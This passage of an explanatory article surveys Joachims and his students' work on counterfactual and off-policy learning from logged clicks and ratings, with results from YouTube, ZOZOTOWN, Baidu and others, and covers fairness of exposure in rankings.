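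It leaves a trace, because the weights should average 1. An average far from 1 means the policy is repeating the log or avoiding it. The self-normalized estimator uses this fact by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of records:

R̂(π) = Σ (*w*ᵢ × lossᵢ) ÷ Σ *w*ᵢ

The result is a weighted average of the losses in the log, so it can't fall outside their range, and adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to the estimate. If ad C appeared three times in 1,000 visits and got three clicks, inverse propensity scoring would put its click rate at 300%. The self-normalized estimate would be 100%, which is possible, though it still rests on only three visitors. The estimator has a slight bias that disappears as the log grows.

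Swaminathan and Joachims traced the formula to work by Hale Trotter and John Tukey in 1956. They discovered why learning from logs needs it and developed Norm-POEM, a version of POEM that uses it. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per item. The last column is for a model that had far more information because it was trained on the full labels.

| Dataset (possible labels) | Old system | POEM | Norm-POEM | Full labels |
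|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene (6) | 1.511 | 1.200 | 1.045 | 0.657 |
| Yeast (14) | 5.577 | 4.520 | 3.876 | 2.830 |
| TMC (22) | 3.442 | 2.152 | 2.072 | 1.187 |
| LYRL (4) | 1.459 | 0.914 | 0.799 | 0.222 |

The gains are moderate because POEM's losses here were already shifted to be negative, which helps it. When Swaminathan and Joachims shifted them to be positive, POEM got 17.3 of the 22 labels wrong on TMC, worse than random guessing, and the average weight fell to zero. Norm-POEM's error hardly changed. Norm-POEM still needed the variance penalty, without which its error on TMC rose from 2.07 to 3.61.

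Self-normalization has since become a standard tool, according to *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026), though the paper argues for replacing it with an additive control variate. Self-normalization divides by the average weight, while an additive control variate subtracts a correction based on how far that average is from 1.

### Deep networks

Neural networks learn from a small batch of examples at a time, but the self-normalized estimate doesn't allow this directly because its denominator depends on the whole log. *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke, 2018) introduced BanditNet to get around this problem. Fixing the average weight in advance would make the denominator a constant, and is equivalent to subtracting some constant from every loss and then using ordinary inverse propensity scoring. Sensitivity to such constants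 had broken POEM. BanditNet tunes the constant, since the right value isn't known beforehand, by training one network for each of several values and keeping the one with the best self-normalized estimate.

They tested BanditNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A hand-written policy with an error rate of about 49% guessed a class for each picture, and the log recorded only whether the guess was right. A standard image-recognition network trained on this log with BanditNet had an error rate of 13% with the least data and 8.2% with the most. The lower rate matched that of the same network trained on the correct labels. The network did worse than the hand-written policy when it was trained with plain inverse propensity scoring.

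The result shows that a network can learn about as well from yes-or-no feedback on a mediocre system's guesses as from correct answers, given enough feedback. The test was favourable, though, because there were only ten actions and the feedback was never wrong. A recommender may have millions of items, and people often ignore things they would have liked.

### YouTube and other companies

YouTube has applied the same kind of correction to a catalogue of millions of videos. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) described a system that picks candidate videos for the home page and for the panel beside a playing video. It learns with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. Without a correction, the system could come to favour a video simply because earlier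 versions of the recommender had shown it often. Several recommenders had produced the logs, and YouTube had no record of their propensities, so the researchers trained a second part of the network to estimate them. They weighted each record by the new policy's probability of choosing the video divided by the estimated probability under the old recommenders, and capped the weight at about 20.

In a live test, this correction nearly tripled the share of candidates from outside the most frequently nominated videos. People watched 0.53% more videos, but their total viewing time didn't change significantly. The next version took into account that YouTube shows many videos at once. Once a video is likely enough to appear somewhere on the page, training stops raising its probability, which leaves room for others. This version raised viewing time by 0.85%, which is commercially useful but isn't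 direct evidence that people were more satisfied.

When Chen and colleagues raised the cap from about 20 to about 150, viewing time fell by 0.52%. They compared this to propensity overfitting, citing Swaminathan and Joachims. Normalizing the weights brought no further improvement. They credited the cap to Bottou's team, the weighting to earlier work in reinforcement learning, and the idea of estimating propensities to a 2010 paper by Alex Strehl and colleagues. The Cornell work therefore helped YouTube's researchers explain the drop, but it wasn't the source of their method.

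Joachims co-authored *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016), which presents a public test built from the records of Criteo, an advertising company. The data cover about 100 million ad displays and include the probability with which Criteo chose each ad.

Criteo's data came from a single policy, so nobody could check an estimate for a second policy against that policy's actual results. Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020), in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, solved this with about 26 million records from ZOZOTOWN, Japan's largest online fashion store. For a week in November 2019, the store randomly alternated between a policy that chose items uniformly at random and one that favoured items that had been getting clicks. Researchers can use one policy's log to predict the other's click rate, then check the prediction against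 the click rate recorded in the other's log. The paper cites both of Swaminathan and Joachims's 2015 methods and includes the self-normalized estimator in its comparison.

The random policy's true click rate across the whole catalogue was 0.35%. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, of estimating this rate from the other policy's log.

| Method | 10,000 records | 300,000 records |
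|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity scoring | 0.190 | 0.049 |
| Self-normalized | 0.164 | 0.051 |
| Prediction model alone | 0.080 | 0.103 |
| Doubly robust | 0.120 | 0.048 |
| Doubly robust, large weights shrunk | 0.077 | 0.032 |

With 10,000 records, the error of inverse propensity scoring was more than half the rate it was estimating. The prediction model was much more accurate with that many records but didn't improve with more, because its error came from the model itself. The method in the last row, which Yi Su developed with Dudík and others after working with Joachims, did best here, but other methods beat it when the researchers swapped the roles of the two policies. Saito and colleagues concluded that companies need a reliable way to choose an estimator for their own data and that none existed.

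Joachims has also worked on these methods inside a company. *Self-Normalized Off-Policy Estimators for Ranking*, a paper from Amazon Music that he co-wrote with London, Buchholz and others, extended self-normalization from single actions to ranked lists. Its experiments used synthetic data.

### Untried actions and huge catalogues

Reweighting cannot recover the outcome of an action the old system never took. If a new policy would show such an item 20% of the time, and 10% of those who saw it would click, inverse propensity scoring misses those clicks and underestimates the click rate by 2 percentage points. Swaminathan and Joachims had seen a related effect in 2015, when they made the old system almost deterministic and POEM could only reproduce that system's top choices. In 2020 Noveen Sachdeva, Su and Joachims analysed three ways to handle untried actions: forbidding them, predicting their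 rewards with a model, or limiting how far the new policy may differ from the old one.

A company can also experiment more. YouTube considered purely random recommendations too risky, so it randomised only among videos its model rated highly. When Chen and colleagues trained a model with data from the 5% of users who received these recommendations, viewing time rose by 0.07%.

Inverse propensity scoring can be inaccurate for very large catalogues even when every item has some chance of appearing, because most of those chances are tiny. Yuta Saito, who had led the ZOZOTOWN project before moving to Cornell, worked on this problem with Joachims. In their simulations, increasing the number of actions from 10 to 5,000 multiplied the method's error by more than 300. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, Saito and Joachims (2022) proposed weighting the features of an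 action, such as a film's genre, instead of the action itself. If the old policy showed comedies 30% of the time and the new one would show them 45% of the time, every logged comedy gets a weight of 1.5, however rarely that film appeared. The log then also provides evidence about comedies the old system never showed.

This gives the right answer on average only if the features capture everything about a film that affects the reward. If genre is the only feature, a given viewer must find all comedies equally appealing. More detailed features make this assumption safer but bring back the large weights. Saito and Joachims showed that leaving out some relevant features can reduce the total error because the weights vary much less. Their method needs someone to supply good features, and *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) proposed learning them from the log instead.

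Saito, Jihan Yao and Joachims then moved from evaluating policies to training them. Their algorithm, *POTEC* (2024), divides the actions into clusters. It learns which cluster to choose by weighting the log, which is manageable because there are far fewer clusters than actions. It then picks an action within that cluster using a model that predicts rewards. With 10,000 films in 50 clusters, for example, the weights would apply to 50 options, and the model would only have to compare films within the same cluster.

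### Choosing prompts for language models

In 2025 Haruka Kiyohara, Daniel Cao, Saito and Joachims applied off-policy learning to prompts for language models. Suppose a film service uses a language model to write a one-line description of each film it recommends, and wants the description to suit the viewer. It can add a word to the prompt, such as "romantic" or "suspenseful", and record whether the viewer clicks. The prompt is the action and the click is the reward. Unlike RLHF, this method leaves the language model unchanged and learns only which prompt to use for each viewer.

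With thousands of possible prompts, the weights become as unstable as they do for a large film catalogue. But viewers see only the sentence, not the prompt, and different prompts often produce nearly the same sentence. The researchers' method therefore treats a click on one sentence as evidence about every prompt likely to produce a similar one. Saito's earlier work used genres in much the same way as this method uses sentences. In the researchers' experiments, the method produced better personalised film descriptions than existing methods, especially when there were many prompts. The viewers' responses were simulated, so the experiments don't show how well it would work with real clicks.

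### Swaminathan at Microsoft

Swaminathan joined Microsoft Research after Cornell and kept working on off-policy learning. In 2017 he, Dudík, Langford and others studied systems that choose a whole page of results at once. There are about nine billion ways to fill five places from 100 items, so almost no page appears in the log twice. Their estimator assumes that the value of a page is the sum of what each item contributes in its place. This reduces the problem to 500 combinations of item and place, but the estimator does not account for items that compete with or complement each other.

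He also worked on decisions that affect later ones. A recommendation can change what someone watches next, so a new policy will face different situations from those in the log. YouTube's researchers had ignored this difference to keep their weights stable. Liu, Swaminathan and Agarwal (2019), in *Off-policy Policy Gradient With State Distribution Correction*, estimated how much more or less often each situation would arise under the new policy than in the log, and included that ratio in the weights. A paper by other researchers, *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), extends YouTube's correction to sequences of choices by multiplying the weights of several consecutive recommendations.

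By 2024, Swaminathan was working on feedback richer than a click. With Ching-An Cheng and Allen Nie, he developed Trace, a tool that records the steps a program takes and gives them to a language model along with feedback such as an error message. The model then proposes changes to the program's code or prompts.

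## Tobias Schnabel, Ashudeep Singh and the correction of bias in rankings

Swaminathan's methods correct for what a system chose to show, but users' choices also skew the data. People mostly watch films they expect to like and rate the ones they watch, so a film service gets many ratings from a film's fans and few from everyone else. Tobias Schnabel, another of Joachims's doctoral students, worked on correcting for these gaps.

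### Ratings from people who chose to try something

Suppose 100 people could rate a horror film. Half would give it five stars and half one star, so its true average is 3. If 40% of the fans and 10% of the others rate it, the service receives 20 five-star ratings and 5 one-star ratings, an average of 4.2. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) corrected for this with inverse propensity scoring, which weights each rating by the inverse of the probability that the person rates that item. Each fan's rating counts as 2.5 ratings and each other rating as 10, which gives 50 of each kind and an average of 3. The title compares recommending a film to giving a patient a drug, because in both cases researchers see the outcome only for people who received the treatment.

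Missing ratings also distort tests of recommenders. The researchers filled in every missing entry in a collection of film ratings, so that they had all the answers, and then revealed 5% of them, mostly high ones. They compared two sets of predictions. The first predicted five stars for some one-star ratings and had an average error of 0.102. The second predicted five stars for some four-star ratings and had an average error of 0.026. On the revealed ratings alone, the first set's error appeared to be 0.011 and the second's 0.173, so the worse predictions looked better. The weighted estimates matched the true errors on average.

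To train a recommender, they added the weights to matrix factorization, a standard technique that describes each user and each item with a short list of numbers and combines the two lists to predict a rating. Training minimises

Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² ÷ *p* + λ × (squared size of the numbers)

where the sum covers the ratings people gave, *p* is the propensity of each rating, and the last term discourages the model from fitting quirks in the data. Conventional training leaves out *p*.

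They tested this on two datasets that include ratings of randomly chosen items. In the Yahoo dataset, 15,400 people rated songs of their choice, and 5,400 of them also rated ten random songs. For the second, the researchers asked 290 online workers to shop for a coat in a mock store with 300 coats. Each worker then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. The table gives the mean squared error on the random items.

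| Method | Songs | Coats |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional matrix factorization | 1.891 | 1.202 |
| Earlier method that also models which ratings are missing | 2.175 | 1.214 |
| Propensity-weighted matrix factorization | 0.989 | 1.093 |

The error fell by 48% for songs but only 9% for coats. For songs, the researchers estimated the propensities using about 2,700 of the random ratings. Conventional training had no such sample, so part of the larger gain may come from the extra information. For coats, they used no random ratings and estimated the propensities from details such as the shopper's age and the type of coat. The estimates only need to be better than assuming that every rating was equally likely.

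### Clicks weighted by position

Search results need a similar correction because of position bias. Suppose everyone looks at the first result, which gets 30 clicks per 100 showings, but only one user in five looks at a lower result, which gets 12. Dividing each click rate by the share of users who looked gives 0.30 for the first result and 0.60 for the lower one, so the result with fewer clicks is twice as likely to satisfy someone who sees it.

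Other researchers had already modelled clicks this way, but they needed many people to make the same query before they could estimate how good each result was. That rarely happens when, for instance, someone searches their own email. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, instead weighted each click and learned from all the queries together. They scored a new ranking by adding up, over all clicks,

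(position of the clicked result in the new ranking) ÷ *p*

where *p* is the probability that a user looked at the position where the click occurred. Lower totals are better. If a user clicked a result that only one user in five sees, a ranking that puts it second adds 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 to the total, and one that puts it sixth adds 30. The formula doesn't use results without clicks, so nobody has to decide whether the user rejected them or never saw them.

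Unlike the skipping rule, it also learns from clicks on the top result. A program trained on preferences inferred with the skipping rule tended to reverse the existing ranking.

Their training method, Propensity SVM-Rank, adapts the ranking method Joachims published in 2002. Each clicked result should score higher than every other candidate for that query by a set margin. Training penalises each shortfall in proportion to 1/*p*.

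The search engine estimates the propensities by swapping its top result with a lower one for a small share of queries. If the same kind of result gets clicks 30% of the time in first place and 6% in fifth, people look at fifth place one-fifth as often. Only these ratios matter, since multiplying every propensity by the same number doesn't change which ranking scores best.

The method also works when some clicks are mistaken, provided that people click the relevant results they see more often than the irrelevant ones, and that both click rates are the same at every position. Trust bias violates the second condition, because people favour a result partly because it is ranked at the top. Joachims and his co-authors noted that the model could include trust bias, but they tested the simpler version without it.

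Their simulations used a Yahoo collection of queries with expert relevance labels. Simulated users looked at the result in position *r* with probability 1/*r* and clicked 10% of the irrelevant results they saw, so about a third of all clicks were mistakes. As the number of clicks grew, Propensity SVM-Rank nearly matched a ranking method trained on all the expert labels. The unweighted version barely improved, since more data doesn't remove a bias. But with few clicks, the unweighted version did better, because large weights made the weighted version's estimates unstable. Overestimating how often people look at low results did little harm, but underestimating it could make the ranking worse.

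They then tried the method on a working search engine for scientific articles, using about 7,200 clicks collected over 21 days. They used interleaving to compare the new ranking with two others.

| Propensity SVM-Rank against | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engine's hand-tuned ranking | 87 | 48 | 83 |
| The same training without weights | 95 | 60 | 102 |

Both differences were statistically significant. The second comparison is the better evidence for the correction itself, since only the weights differed, but it covers just 257 queries on one specialist site.

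### The test on Baidu's search logs

Later researchers mostly tested such corrections with simulated clicks, as in the Yahoo experiment. That changed in 2022, when the Chinese search company Baidu released records of 1.2 billion searches and expert relevance grades for about 7,000 queries. In the first experiments on these data, four corrections did no better overall than ignoring position bias. But those experiments had problems, and a random ordering of the results would have beaten every method tested.

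In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) ran a more careful test. They removed placeholder entries that made up over 20% of the documents and estimated position bias from Baidu's own logs. Some of their estimates came from a technique Joachims had helped develop in 2019. It compares clicks on the same result when it happened to appear in different positions, so the engine doesn't have to swap results deliberately. They trained small ranking models on 1.8 million searches and language models on a larger sample. They measured how well each ranking agreed with the experts' grades, giving more credit for good results near the top.

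| What the researchers trained | No correction | Propensity weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, one result at a time | 7.55 | 7.44 |
| Small model, whole lists | 7.84 | 7.89 |
| Language model, one result at a time | 7.25 | 6.30 |
| Language model, whole lists | 8.48 | 7.45 |

Random ordering scored 6.69. Training on whole lists helped much more than correcting for position, and weighting made the language models considerably worse. Another correction, which learns relevance and position bias together, raised the first language model's score from 7.25 to 7.46. But BM25, a 1990s formula that matches words in a query to words in a page without using clicks, scored 9.54, higher than every model trained on clicks.

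The obvious explanation would be that Baidu's users had little position bias, but four ways of measuring it agreed that the bias was strong. The corrections also made the models better at predicting clicks, so they were capturing something real. Hager and colleagues considered several other explanations:

- Users' behaviour may be too complex for a model that considers only position.
- The models learned from Baidu's top ten results, while the experts also graded pages from much further down. Only 12.7% of the graded queries appeared in the training data.
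- Baidu's ranking was already good, which limits what its clicks can teach.
- Experts and users may want different things from a search.

The last possibility matters most for interpreting the result. Propensity weighting is meant to recover what users find relevant, and users judged the rankings in the Cornell trial. The Baidu test shows that the correction doesn't reliably bring a ranking closer to expert opinion, which matters to people who build search engines to satisfy experts. It doesn't show which ranking Baidu's users would have preferred, though an interleaving test could have measured that. Hager and colleagues also limited their conclusions to this dataset.

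Research since then has mostly tried to describe users' behaviour more accurately. Niu, Yan and Wen (2025), in *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, allowed browsing habits to differ between users, and found that their correction worked on two partly simulated datasets and a real one. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) proposed propensities for whole queries as well as for single results. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) criticised the usual practice of combining every bias into a single propensity, which makes it hard to separate position bias from trust bias. These refinements could help if the model of clicking was too simple, but they won't close the gap if experts and users disagree about what is relevant.

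### Fairness of exposure

Position bias also affects the people and businesses in a ranking. For example, a job applicant ranked near the bottom may never get an interview. Ashudeep Singh, who had worked on *Recommendations as Treatments*, studied this problem in his doctoral research. An item's exposure is the share of users' attention it receives from its position. In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Singh and Joachims (2018) argued that ranking systems have responsibilities to the items they rank as well as to their users.

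Their main example has six applicants for a software job. The three men have merits of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, where 0.80 means that 80% of employers would find the applicant relevant. The three women have merits of 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Ranking by merit puts all the men above the women. If the attention at position *j* is 1/log₂(1 + *j*), the six positions receive 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43, 0.39 and 0.36. The women's average exposure is then 0.39 and the men's 0.71, a difference of 45%, although the women's average merit is only 4% lower.

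One remedy is to give both groups equal average exposure, but this ignores merit altogether. If the women's merits were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, about every second position would still go to an applicant whom almost no employer wanted. Singh and Joachims therefore also proposed making exposure proportional to merit:

exposure(A) ÷ merit(A) = exposure(B) ÷ merit(B)

where both quantities are averages over a group. In the original example, the men should get about 0.56 and the women 0.54.

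A single fixed order usually can't hit such targets exactly, but a random choice between orders can. Showing the men first 53% of the time and the women first 47% of the time would do it here. That is only one of many suitable mixtures, and their algorithm finds the one that is most useful to employers:

1. Set up a table with the probability that each applicant appears in each position. Every row and column must add up to 1.
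2. Use linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, to find the table with the highest expected usefulness that satisfies the fairness rule.
3. Convert the table into a list of complete rankings, each with its own probability.
4. Draw one of these rankings for each user. Basing the draw on the user's identity means that someone who repeats a search sees the same order.

The idea was not unique to Cornell. Asia Biega, Krishna Gummadi and Gerhard Weikum independently published a similar rule for individual items in 2018.

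### Learning a fair ranking

The 2018 algorithm starts from merits that someone has already estimated. Singh and Joachims (2019), in *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, instead trained the ranking system to be fair from the start. In their method, Fair-PG-Rank, a model gives each item a score and draws a ranking from the top down. The chance of choosing an item next is exp(its score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over the items that remain. With two items this is the Bradley-Terry model. Training maximises

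usefulness to users − λ × unfairness

so a larger λ gives fairness more weight. Unfairness counts only cases in which the item or group with more merit also gets more exposure per unit of merit. This solves a practical problem with the earlier rule, which is sometimes impossible to satisfy. In the job example, no ranking can give the men more than 1.82 times the women's exposure, even if they have 40 times the merit.

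In one simulated test, two features together determined an item's merit, but the second was missing for a minority group. As Singh and Joachims raised λ, Fair-PG-Rank relied less on the second feature and the rankings became fairer. The 2018 algorithm, which used merits predicted from the faulty feature, made the rankings less fair as they tightened its rule. Fair-PG-Rank also reduced the gap between men and women in a ranking task made from German credit records. In both tests, though, it learned from merit labels that the researchers treated as correct. Labels based on employers' prejudiced choices would carry that prejudice into the "fair" ranking. Singh and Joachims acknowledged in the 2018 paper that the men's small advantage might come from biased employers, but they set that problem aside.

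Fairness can also make rankings somewhat less relevant to users. In the job example, equal exposure lowers the ranking's quality score by only 0.4%, but the loss grows when merits differ widely. Singh and Joachims replied that the right balance depends on the setting. Job applicants have a much stronger claim to be seen than books in a library. Sellers in an online marketplace also have a claim, and Joachims spoke about fairness to them in 2020.

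Exposure is hard to measure. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) pointed out that an eye-catching item can draw more attention than its position suggests, and proposed showing fewer rankings whose exposure is unknown.

*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (Singh, Kempe and Joachims, 2021) was the group's fullest response to the problem of estimating merit. It argued that uncertainty about merit is itself a main cause of unfairness. Suppose two products have average ratings of 3.9 and 3.8 stars from ten reviews each. The first may have only a 55% chance of being better, yet an ordinary system would always rank it first. Under the paper's rule, an item with probability ρ of being among the best *k* must appear in the top *k* with probability at least φ × ρ. With φ = 1, the second product comes first 45% of the time. With φ = 0.8, it comes first at least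 36% of the time, which leaves the system more freedom to favour the product that is more likely to be better.

They tested this in a paper recommender for people attending KDD 2020, a data-mining conference, and gave half the users the fairer rankings. Both there and in simulations with film ratings, rankings with a high level of fairness were only slightly less useful to users. The loss might be larger where the system has more information about merit or where a bad recommendation has worse consequences than a few minutes of wasted reading.

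This rule addresses the objection that merit is uncertain, but it abandons the 2018 principle that a small advantage should bring only a small reward, because it considers only who is better and not by how much. If the six applicants' merits were known for certain, it would put the three men on top every time, which was the outcome Singh and Joachims had set out to prevent.

### Schnabel and Singh in industry

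Schnabel joined Microsoft Research after Cornell. In 2020 he and Paul Bennett published a method that uses small annotated datasets to correct bias in recommendations of similar items, much as the Yahoo experiment had used a small sample of random ratings.

Singh went to Pinterest, an image-sharing service. In 2023 he and colleagues there described changes to its search and recommendations that showed a wider range of skin tones in beauty and fashion results. Pinterest adopted the changes, but their aim was diversity, which Singh and Joachims had distinguished from fairness in 2018. Diversity makes results more useful to the person searching, whereas fairness is owed to the ranked items themselves.
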